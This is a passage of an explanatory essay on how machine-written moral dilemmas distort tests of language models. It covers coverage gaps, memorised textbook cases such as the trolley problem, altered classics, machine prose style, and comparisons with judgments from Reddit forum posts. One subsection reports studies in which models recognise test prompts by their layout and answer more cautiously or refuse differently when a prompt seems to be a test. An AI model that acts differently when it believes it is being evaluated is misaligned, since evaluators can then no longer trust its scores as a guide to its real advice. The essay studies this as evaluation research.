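However, fill distance only measures coverage of the pool. If no text in the pool involves slapping a parent, the distance can be zero even though the topic is missing. Embeddings also respond to setting and style. Two stories about splitting a care bill, one set in a hospital and one in a fishing village, may lie farther apart than a story about a slap and a story about a raised voice, although the second pair differs far more morally. Claude 3 Haiku wrote only 2.4 percent of the usable texts in PersonaHate, yet its texts were the closest match for 5.8 percent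 of the regions in the combined set. The distances can't show whether it contributed unusual content or only an unusual style.

### When a narrow test is enough

A researcher can reply that no test covers everything, and that gaps are harmless if the test is presented as covering only a narrow domain. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), for example, asks only whether a witness should report a crime, and varies the seriousness of the crime and the witness's relationship to the offender, from stranger to family member. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to other kinds of dilemma, partly because reporting a crime has a relatively clear expected answer.

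The reply works for topics outside the domain, but the test still needs to cover the domain itself. GPT-4 wrote the crimes for this test, which are assault, fraud and burglary. Those three types could all be covered without a case of violence within a family, where the witness may depend on the offender for a home and their closeness could affect the decision differently.

*DailyDilemmas* is meant to cover only daily life. Its generator started from everyday actions such as eating a food one dislikes, and one resulting dilemma concerns a dinner guest whose host serves the wrong dish. But daily life also includes addiction, violent partners and friends who talk about suicide, so a set without them would not fully cover its own subject. A test meant to cover disputes between relatives over a parent's care needs the case in which Maria slapped her mother. Scores on a test about splitting the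 bills, which can leave that case out, are no reason to trust a model's advice to a carer who has just slapped a parent.

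## Textbook dilemmas and remembered answers

A language model asked for a moral dilemma on no particular topic can reuse one of a few famous ones. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Heinz dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug he can't afford for his dying wife. In the lifeboat dilemma, an overcrowded boat will sink unless some of the passengers go overboard. In the whistleblower dilemma, someone has evidence that their employer is breaking the law and must choose between reporting it and staying loyal.

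Language models readily produce classic moral dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, because textbooks, journal articles and exam questions repeat them. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. According to *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), philosophers devised such dilemmas because the main ethical theories lead to different verdicts on them.

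Researchers who test language models have since published more text about textbook dilemmas. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) used the trolley and Heinz dilemmas. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used both, along with the lifeboat, a stolen-food case and two others. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, including one with a trolley heading for five lobsters. Papers like these usually print the dilemmas and some of the models' arguments, which can become training text for later models.

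Some training sets include classic plots on purpose. For *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers extracted 185 dilemmas from four classic books, more from *Les Misérables* than from any other, and trained a model on 156 of them. The hero of that novel goes to prison for stealing bread, so the stolen-food case would resemble the training data of such a model.

Nobody appears to have counted how often language models produce these plots when asked for a dilemma, but Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse stories make heavy repetition plausible. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tried to avoid superficial rewordings of one template by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write a dilemma for each combination of moral tension, relationship, field of life and complicating factor. This helps vary the settings, but many of the dilemmas could still use the trolley plot.

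### Recalling an answer and working one out

A model that recommends diverting the trolley may be recalling that exact text and the answer that usually follows it. It may instead recognise the type of problem and give the usual answer for the type. Or it may apply a principle, such as saving as many lives as possible, to the facts it was given. Two changes to the problem help to separate these possibilities. One is a disguise:

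> Deadly gas is leaking into a care-home lounge where five residents are asleep. Maria can close a valve, but the gas will then fill the room where Eleanor is sleeping.

The other change keeps the trolley and the lever but says that the five people on the track are already dead.

| How the model answers | Published trolley problem | Gas leak | Trolley problem with five dead people |
|---|---|---|---|
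| Recalls the text | Divert | Nothing to recall | Divert |
| Gives the usual answer for the type | Divert | Divert | Divert |
| Tries to save the most lives | Divert | Divert | Do nothing |

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all called pulling the lever in the published trolley problem permissible, classed their reasoning as utilitarian and gave their confidence as 5 out of 5. This agreement would be expected whether the models were applying the same principle or repeating the same textbook answer.

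Sometimes a model's answer shows that the model recognized the type of dilemma. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports 1,000 replies from GPT-4o to a trolley question. One reply that committed to neither option began "In the classic Trolley Problem" and recited the standard numbers. In another, GPT-4o wrote that it needed the specifics of the scenario, then described what the problem typically involves.

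### Why a search for copied text misses a plot

The most direct way to find remembered items is to search the training data for them. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in that data. The usual method looks for runs of words that appear in both the test items and the training data, and OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that this method requires the full training data and can miss rephrased text. Few models, OLMo among them, have public training data.

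Even with the data, a search for matching phrases would not link the gas leak to the trolley problem. The gas story shares no two consecutive words with this version: "A runaway trolley is heading towards five people. You can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill one." Searching by embedding might also fail, because the settings are so different.

*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) presents the trolley problem both in the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's wording and disguised as an airplane crash. Thomson wrote that "Mrs. Foot has arranged" for a workman to be on the side track, and a search for that phrase would find the first version. It could miss the airplane version, which need not contain any of Thomson's phrases.

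A model that knows the usual answer to a dilemma has an advantage when the plot is retold, although this arguably isn't contamination, because no copy of the item is in the training data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which training on altered versions of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean material from the same field. Those experiments used approximate copies rather than whole new stories, so the advantage from a shared plot alone may be smaller.

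A completion test can detect memorised text without access to the training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists one definition under which a model has memorised a text if a prompt shorter than the text makes it reproduce the whole. A researcher can therefore give a model the first part of a published dilemma and see whether it continues word for word. This test also detects only memorised wording, so it would not show that a model has learned the usual pattern of trolley stories.

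### Comparing published items with new ones

If a model does much better on published dilemmas than on equally hard new ones, memory is a likely reason. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) used five dilemmas from an established questionnaire, including Heinz, and four new ones written by its authors. In one of the new ones, Timmy must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing a bug that could expose customers' data. The Heinz and Timmy dilemmas differ in much more than when they were written, so a gap in a model's performance between them means little unless people also answer both to show whether they are equally hard.

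*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) reuses old material and checks it against new material. It starts from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a published questionnaire of nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, which means helping everyone equally even when it requires personal sacrifice. Four concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help a larger number. Reusing the scale allows models to be compared with existing human ratings. Most of the 15 models rejected instrumental harm and endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than the public did.

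Marraffini and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the original statements as examples and had it write 110 more. Three experts rated the new statements, and 90 remained after corrections. Nine models rated both sets, for 18 comparisons. In all but one, the average ratings of the two sets differed by significantly less than one point. Marraffini and colleagues take this as strong evidence that their findings are robust.

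The result makes it unlikely that the models' answers depended on nine memorised sentences. The models may still know the usual answers to statements of this type, because GPT-4 modelled the new statements on the old ones. One point is also a generous margin. On impartial beneficence, Llama 3 70B scored 0.36 above the public's average with the original statements and 0.83 above that same average with the new ones. No people rated the new statements, so the public's average might have been higher on them too.

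Writers can also try to disguise published material. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to retell posts from the Reddit forum that *Scruples* draws on. The same model then judged three times whether each retelling came from that forum, and the paper kept only the 7.2 percent that it never flagged. This removes the forum's style, but a model can still remember the quarrel and its verdict without recognising the source. The filter probably also removed the stories most typical of the forum.

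Rewriting a test item can also damage it. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) gives the example of a moral question that asks which of two people did something clearly wrong, one who left a hotel iron on or one who abandoned his family. A model updated the question to avoid contamination, and the new version asks for the philosophical definition of a moral wrong. An expert disagreed with the answer the model supplied, and philosophers would dispute all four options. A lower score on the new version would not show whether a tested model had memorized the original.

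New items also don't stay useful for long. *MORABLES* (2025), a test built on fables, warns that most models have probably seen both the stories and their morals, and concludes that entirely new stories would be a better remedy than altered ones, though a costly one. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that people quickly copy new benchmarks to repositories and forums, where they are hard to exclude from later training data. Unpublished vignettes, such as those Kilov and colleagues used in 2025, avoid this problem only until they are published.

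Reusing a dilemma sometimes allows comparisons that new items could not. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) adopts the design of the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey about whom to spare in an unavoidable accident. Software fills a fixed plot with one to five characters on each side, varying features such as age, fitness and species, and the researchers translated the resulting scenarios into more than 100 languages. Keeping the plot constant allows comparison of languages with one another and of models with people. However, the test covers only one plot, which appears many times in every model's training data.

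### Altered classics

Changing the facts so that the usual answer becomes wrong is the most direct test of whether a model is responding to the case it was given. Another advantage is that the altered case often has a right answer even when the original has none. Philosophers still argue about the trolley problem, but if the five people on the track are already dead, it is wrong to kill a living person to protect their bodies.

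The best evidence from moral cases comes from medicine. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered well-known cases and puzzles in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025). In one standard case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child, and the usual answer is that doctors should override them. In the altered version, the parents have already consented. According to a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where two of the researchers work, many models still recommended overriding a refusal.

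They also altered the riddle in which a surgeon says of an injured boy, "he's my son", although the boy's father was in the car with him. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the text stated that the surgeon was the boy's father.

Soffer and colleagues ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage from their paper quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2025). The passage presents its examples as cases where models struggled, so they show that the error happens but not how common it is across medical ethics.

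Larger studies use logic puzzles and riddles, which are easier to score. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. Leading models were close to perfect on the originals, but OpenAI's o3 solved only 59.7 percent of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 and GPT-4o 29.5. A common error was to give the original puzzle's solution.

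*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and a literal version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the literal version he rides out on Monday, and there is no trick. The models got 84.9 percent of the riddles and 50.7 percent of the literal versions right. A group of 100 adults got 50.5 percent of the riddles and 80.5 percent of the literal versions right.

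Fascendini and colleagues also tested memorisation by giving each model the first 40 percent of each riddle to complete. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the literal version. Memory is the likely explanation, since a riddle being easy should not make its literal version harder.

The researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, and people's low score on the originals suggests that most had never heard them. The study therefore makes an uneven comparison between models that know the answers and people who don't. People who know the surgeon riddle well might also answer "his mother" before reading to the end.

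Reasoning before answering seems to help. In the 2025 puzzle study, o3, which reasons at length, solved about twice as many variants as GPT-4o. The nine models in the riddle study answered without their extended reasoning modes, so their scores probably understate what they can do. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 91 percent of items correctly across both kinds. But reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar problem. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), one model read that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, dismissed this as trivial, and solved the standard problem about breeding rabbits.

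High failure rates should be interpreted with care because researchers sometimes select for them. The instructions in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were to edit a famous puzzle until its solution was trivial, check that large models still got it wrong, and try again if they didn't. A high failure rate on such a set is partly a result of this selection.

Evidence on how models from 2026 handle altered moral cases is thin. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a vendor's informal poll of four models, used a trolley case in which the five people had tied themselves to the track on purpose and the one person had tripped. Gemini 3.1 Pro would do nothing, because the five had chosen their position. Grok 4.20 would pull the lever, which looks like the remembered answer, but its explanation mentions both changes and gives more weight to the number of lives, which is a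 defensible view. An altered case can show that a model is repeating a remembered answer only if the change makes that answer clearly wrong.

### Is knowing the classics a form of moral education?

One could object that people also learn ethics from standard cases. Teachers use Heinz and the trolley problem to bring out considerations that students would otherwise miss, and *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) notes that philosophers have proposed dilemmas for debate for generations. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) describes ChatGPT defending Heinz's theft with reasons suited to several levels of moral development, and suggests that models could use examples learned from general text to solve moral problems. Judges do much the same when they decide a new case by comparing it with an old one.

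The objection is sound if the question is whether a model has learned the standard cases and the arguments about them, but it is weaker when the facts change. A student who understands the trolley problem knows which changes would matter. In one variant from *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, the five people are already near death and the one is a young child. A student who still says "five is more than one" without comment has memorized an answer without understanding it. A model that tells doctors to override parents who have consented makes a worse mistake, because it applies the standard answer to a conflict that doesn't exist.

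The objection also fails when researchers use the score to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar problems, or to compare the model with people who have never seen the items. Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice bring a case like the forum post about Mum's care. No textbook gives a standard answer to that quarrel, so a model's good score on Heinz, however the model achieved it, is weak evidence about its advice.

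## Uniform prose and how models respond to it

When a researcher steers a generator away from the famous plots, it still writes in its usual style. Maria's story opens with her name, gives her job a few words later, and ends on what she "must decide". None of this bears on whether she should ask David for help. A stylistic signature is a regularity of wording, sentence form or story structure that has no moral content. The word "selflessly" in the story is not part of the signature, because it praises Maria and so can leak a verdict. A signature gives no reason for any verdict, so it distorts a test only if the evaluated models respond to the prose itself.

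### How model prose differs from human prose

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the results with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary drawn from the linguist Douglas Biber's work.

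GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and phrases joined by words like "and" 1.9 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts. Maria's story has small examples of the three grammatical habits in "struggling to balance", "responsibility" and "work and her own family".

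Two of the six were Llama 3 base models, trained only to predict text. They stayed much closer to human rates than their instruction-tuned versions, so most of the signature seems to come from instruction tuning. Larger models did not write more like people than smaller ones.

Those models date from 2024, but the habits have lasted. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), every model used participial clauses and nominalizations more often than people did in every kind of writing compared, except for the Qwen models on short fiction. Fiction is the closest of those kinds to a vignette, so a given generator may not have every habit.

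*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that model texts contained 7.1 three-part phrases per document, compared with 3.7 for human experts, and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions as the experts' texts. Chatbots also often deny one description and replace it with a grander one, a figure of speech called epanorthosis, which is the subject of *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026). For example, a vignette might read, "Maria is not asking for money. She is asking to be seen."

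Human and machine stories also differ in structure. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared stories by human authors with stories that five recent models wrote from the same 10,272 premises. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. A classifier given features such as plot, character and time, but no style features, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human stories from machine ones. The models tended to state their themes outright, keep to one tidy plot and let the main character's choice settle the ending. Human authors made their characters' choices more morally ambiguous, which is a difference in moral content as well as a sign of who wrote the story.

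Models also often name the protagonist and give them a job when nobody asks for either. Of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, 19,864 named a character and 15,807 gave an occupation. The closing "must decide" may come more from the prompt. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 turn film synopses into dilemmas, they asked for a protagonist with a role, a background, a conflict between two options, and a one-line question that requires a choice. Any generator that followed those instructions would produce much the same outline.

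To call something a signature of machine prose, a researcher needs to know how much human texts vary. The method in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average difference between model and human texts by the standard error of the difference between two consecutive passages by the same human:

shift = mean(model − human) / SE(human passage 1 − human passage 2)

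For moral items, the human texts in this formula should be vignettes. If they were forum posts, the shift would mostly reflect the difference between the two genres. The spread of the texts matters as well as their average, because people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do, as the counts in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) show.

### Is familiar text easier?

One way a signature could affect scores is by making items easier to process. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the average surprise of a text of n words is

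S = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives "decide" a probability of one half after "Maria must", that word adds 1 bit of surprise. If it gives "cat" a probability of one in a thousand where the forum post mentions the vet, that word adds about 10 bits. A text with low surprise resembles what the model would write, and the model's training data may also include more judgments on similar texts.

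The evidence for this is indirect. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* that models score higher on machine-written reading tests than on human-written ones, but simpler questions could explain that as easily as familiar wording. Russell and colleagues tested Binoculars, a detector that relies on how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. It scored 55.9 on their stories, where always answering "machine" would score about 45. This is evidence against the idea, since machine-written stories were evidently not much more predictable than human ones, at least to those two models and at that length.

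Machine prose may also be harder for people to read. In *llm style*, his annotated list of later research, Reinhart describes a 2026 paper by Clark, Martin and Mahowald on why AI-generated language is difficult to read. They found that models more often use inanimate subjects with verbs that suit living things, and that most models string more nouns together. If generated vignettes take effort for people to read but not for models, a comparison between the two would favour the models for reasons unrelated to morality.

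### Options written in a model's style

Evaluated models might also prefer an answer option because it sounds like a model wrote it. The main evidence comes from MoralAltDataset, which Choi and colleagues published in June 2026. It has 307 dilemmas, 156 from the film synopses and 151 about situations an AI agent might face. To each dilemma's two original options, the researchers added a compromise that keeps a core aim from each side and an option that reframes the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone the original options ignored. In Maria's case, a compromise might have David pay for a carer two days a week, and a reframed option might have Maria and David ask Eleanor what help she wants.

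People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma. Each model's verdict was its majority answer over five wordings of the prompt. The table shows how often each group chose one of the two added options.

| Who chose | Added options written by people | Added options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60.4% | 62.2% |
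| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Eight other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Six open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

A judge choosing at random would pick added options half the time. All 15 models picked them more often when GPT-5 was the writer, by margins from 14 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 52 (Qwen 3.5 122B). GPT-5's own margin was 45 points, close to the average of 41, so a preference for its own text explains little. If style is responsible, the models share that style.

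GPT-5 had also written or reworded the two original options in all 307 dilemmas. Where people wrote the two added options, the models were choosing between two machine-written options and two human-written ones. Where GPT-5 wrote them, all four were machine-written, so a preference for machine-written prose could not have favoured the added pair. Style might therefore explain why the models passed over the human-written options, but not why they chose GPT-5's additions 82 percent of the time.

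### Why the gap is only suggestive

No dilemma had both kinds of added option, and the 143 dilemmas with GPT-5's additions may have been better suited to compromise. The human judges chose both kinds about equally often, which is some evidence against this, but a feature of the dilemmas could affect models' choices without affecting people's.

The researchers also discarded GPT-5's options when they contradicted the scenario, were not feasible or did not fit the intended type. They reviewed the human-written options too, and human writers could skip dilemmas they found too difficult. The two sets were therefore selected differently, and the totals don't show the effect of each selection.

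Another possible explanation is that the models chose GPT-5's options because they were better. In a separate comparison, crowd raters saw options by different writers for the same dilemmas. GPT-5's compromises won 58.0 percent of their comparisons overall, and the human-written ones won 29.3 percent. For reframed options, the figures were 67.7 and 23.7 percent. But if quality explains the models' choices, it is odd that the human judges showed no such preference when they had to pick one of four.

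The prompt was part of the reason models chose the added options so often. It told them to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and a compromise almost by definition helps resolve a conflict. When the researchers retested 12 models with a neutral prompt, all of them chose the added options less often, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 56.0 to 46.3 percent. It isn't clear whether the prompt also affects the gap between the two writers.

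Choi and colleagues call the gap descriptive for these reasons, but they already have the material for a better test. GPT-5 and 12 other models also wrote additions for the 164 dilemmas that have human ones, though the researchers used these only to rate quality. The test would offer each evaluated model the human pair in one run and the GPT-5 pair for the same dilemma in another. If people then reworded GPT-5's options without changing the actions, a further run could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the actions.

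### What changes when two options become four

Given four options, people and most models chose the compromise more often than any other option. A model's answer to a two-way question therefore doesn't show that it considers either action best, and a test that infers values from such answers may instead be measuring what a model does when it can't choose a compromise.

The values expressed by the choices, as labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.6, also changed when the new options appeared. In the film dilemmas, wisdom rose by 5.8 percentage points in people's choices and 8.4 in GPT-5's. Freedom fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points among the seven models shown, but by only 0.8 among people. Different participants answered the two-way and four-way versions, so the changes among people are differences between groups.

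Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more strongly on the added options. When the human majority chose an added option, the average model chose one of the added pair 69 percent of the time in the film dilemmas and 65 percent in the AI ones. When the majority chose an original option, the average model also chose an original option about 50 percent of the time in both sets. But the models chose added options in about 60 percent of all cases, so choosing without regard to the human verdict would already give agreement of about 60 percent on added options and 40 percent on original ones. The models beat that baseline by a similar margin on both.

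### Does the prose reveal a test?

A model that recognises a test might answer it differently from a user's question, which would make its scores a poor guide to its advice. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Kumar and colleagues found that open models can tell test prompts from ordinary requests moderately well, but lose much of this ability when they can't infer a prompt's purpose from its layout. Describing a request as hypothetical or real also changed how often some models refused it.

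Layout seems to matter far more than prose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When DeepSeek-V3 recast ordinary requests in a benchmark layout, such as multiple choice, a classifier labelled 94.5 percent of them as tests. When DeepSeek-V3 only rewrote them in a formal academic tone, the classifier labelled almost none as tests, so machine-written prose alone did not produce the label. These results cover one small model's internal activity, not its answers.

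A moral scenario that ends with "Action A" and "Action B" is laid out like a test no matter who wrote the story, so changing the prose would probably not hide its purpose. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), test-like wording made one open model's answers longer and more cautious but barely changed their accuracy. Extra caution matters more on a moral test than on an arithmetic problem, because a hedged verdict may count as a different verdict.

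### Rewriting each scenario in the other style

A style-matching control rewrites every human scenario in a model's style and every generated one in a human style, while keeping the facts fixed. Here is Maria's story again:

> Maria's a committed nurse. She's looked after her mum, Eleanor, for two years and never wanted anything for it. Her brother David's done well in business but hardly ever comes round or offers to help. She's worn out, what with work and her own family. Does she ask him to share the caring, or carry on by herself to keep the peace?

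Replacing "her own family" with "the kids" would have added the fact that she has children. Telling the story in the first person would also have changed more than style, since readers may discount what people claim on their own behalf.

Suppose an evaluated model then agrees with a human panel's majority verdict at these rates:

| Source of the facts | Told like a forum post | Told like a vignette |
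|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 70% | 78% |
| Generated vignettes | 84% | 90% |

The gap between the untouched forum posts and the untouched vignettes is 20 points. Style accounts for 8 points in the first row and 6 in the second, an average of 7, and the facts account for the other 13. As with loaded wording, a neutral paraphrase would serve as the baseline.

The closest published procedure is in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each test-like prompt without changing its meaning, and the researchers gave several models both the original and the best rewrite. The rewrites changed the wording but also removed formatting and shortened the prompts, whereas a test of prose alone would keep the original layout.

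Using a model as the rewriter is risky. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when researchers asked for minimal edits to human essays, models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. In a moral scenario, added adjectives can easily convey praise or blame.

Rewriting towards a human style has the opposite problem, since some of the model's signature tends to survive. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 mini rated how much 998 real messages to chatbots, and a model's reconstructions of them, sounded like a user. The real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 and the reconstructions 2.94. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) showed in experiments that model polishing also narrows the range of styles while keeping the meaning, so a hundred vignettes rewritten as forum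 posts might all sound like one person posting. Further training on the target genre may help. Reinhart's list includes a study in which training models on tweets greatly reduced the differences between their tweets and human ones.

Restyling also doesn't change the plot. The machine stories that Russell and colleagues studied were still easy to tell from human ones after editing for style, with a score of 93.9. Maria's story has a single plot thread in both versions, so the control can't show how that affects a verdict.

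Finally, someone has to read the rewrites to catch errors. In Devbunova's study, some of DeepSeek-V3's multiple-choice versions came with the answer already filled in, and before she removed these answers, the classifier labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the rewrites as tests. For moral scenarios, a reader who doesn't know which version came first could list the facts in each. If a fact appears on only one list, the pair needs correcting.

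## Machine-written items compared with cases from real life

Rewriting a scenario in another style doesn't change its facts, which a language model chose in Maria's story and a tired daughter chose in the forum post. Either the facts or the wording could make machine-written items easier. Before separating these causes, it helps to check whether models score higher on items that a model wrote than on comparable items that people wrote. The best-controlled evidence comes from reading comprehension, where every question has a right answer.

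### Rebuilding two reading tests

Gill and colleagues started from two tests that ask questions about Wikipedia passages. DROP requires counting, arithmetic or comparison. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement, such as whether a man could still play his guitar after a fire that spared only a guitar and a car. Each CondaQA question comes with a bundle of four passages: the original, a paraphrase, one that changes what is negated and one without the negation. A model gets credit for the bundle only if it answers all four correctly.

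GPT-4 Turbo then wrote new questions and edits. It followed the instructions given to the crowd workers badly, so the team wrote new prompts, had it write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automated checks. One of the researchers judged 72.8 percent of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7 percent of the DROP questions valid.

Sixteen language-technology researchers compared human and machine versions, shown in random order, and chose the one that better met the specification. They preferred the machine versions in five of six categories, though by margins of 1 to 13 points and with many ties. For DROP edits that add a step of reasoning, they preferred the human versions by 34 to 19 percent. Gill and colleagues think the researchers usually preferred the machine versions because they were simpler and kept closer to the definitions, while people interpreted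 the definitions in their own ways and added flair.

The team then gave both versions to five models. The DROP score measures word overlap with the right answer, and the other scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, machine | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, machine | Bundles, human | Bundles, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
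| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the machine-written DROP questions, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last on the human-written questions to first on the machine-written ones, while Llama 3.3 went from first on the human-written bundles to last on the machine-written ones. Gill and colleagues therefore call Llama 3.3 the exception to their finding, although its DROP score rose more than any other model's. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained no more than the other models, so a preference for its own text is unlikely to explain the gains.

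The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. The bundle percentages are consistent with sets of 43 and 44 bundles, so Llama 3.3's fall from first to last amounts to about six bundles. The human-written DROP sample was also unusually hard. On the larger set of human-written questions it came from, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 3.3 scored 70.9, which would shrink their gains on the machine-written questions to about 7 and 4 points. The smaller sample is still the fairer comparison because its human-written and machine-written questions use the same passages.

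Selection may have favored the machine-written questions too. Three people answered each valid machine-written question, and the team kept only those on which at least two agreed, but it used the human-written questions with their original answers. Some of the human-written questions may therefore be hard because they are flawed. Flaws can't explain most of the models' errors, though, since people score 92 percent on the original CondaQA and 96 percent on the original DROP.

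Gill and colleagues studied two tests and one generator from 2024. They suspect that the step-by-step prompts that made their questions valid may also have made the questions easier. They did not compare the two versions for variety or coverage, where stories that keep reusing Elias and his lighthouse are weakest.

### Posts that strangers judge

A reading question is harder if more models get it wrong. But a low score on a moral item without an agreed answer may only mean that people disagree, so the evidence from moral items is harder to interpret.

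Most of the real-life cases come from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, which researchers have used for years. *Scruples* contains 625,000 human evaluations of 32,000 dilemmas, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), and *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) used a larger set from the same forum.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, had seven models judge 10,826 forum posts by choosing one of the forum's five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the judge needs more information. The forum's official verdict is the one in the comment with the most upvotes after subtracting downvotes.

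In one post, an 18-year-old woman with social anxiety asks the writer, her sibling, to buy emergency contraception that the shop keeps locked up. The writer tells her to do it herself. The top commenter blamed the writer, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave the same verdict. The verdicts from Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 favored the writer, those from GPT-4 and Mistral faulted nobody, and Gemma's faulted both.

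The results for this post are typical of the study. Each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but the models seldom agreed with one another, and their verdicts differed substantially from the forum's. Their pooled verdicts came closer to the forum's consensus. All seven models are now several generations old, so the study can't show how well today's models match the forum.

### Agreement on clear and divided cases

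*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares newer models, up to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, with the whole spread of the forum's verdicts. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. After the retelling and filtering described earlier, 1,618 dilemmas remained, with about 32 human judgments each. The researchers reduced every judgment to "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. They measured the mismatch as

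Δ = | share of people who accept − share of the model's answers that accept |

If 20 of 32 people accept an act and a model accepts it all 32 times, Δ is 1 − 0.625, or 0.375. The average Δ was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a council that mixed answers from all the models.

The models matched people's verdicts well where at least nine in ten people agreed, but much less well where people were close to evenly divided, with Δ about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the council. Models often settled on one answer for the divided cases, and an earlier version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reported that this answer was usually "acceptable".

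Much of this decline follows from the measure. A judge who always gives the majority's verdict would have a Δ of 0.05 on dilemmas where the majority is 95 percent and 0.45 on dilemmas where it is 55 percent. A thoughtful person asked the same question 32 times would probably also repeat one answer. A high Δ on divided cases therefore shows that a model doesn't reproduce the public's disagreement, which matters if people rely on it for a range of views, but it doesn't show that the model judges those cases worse than a single person would.

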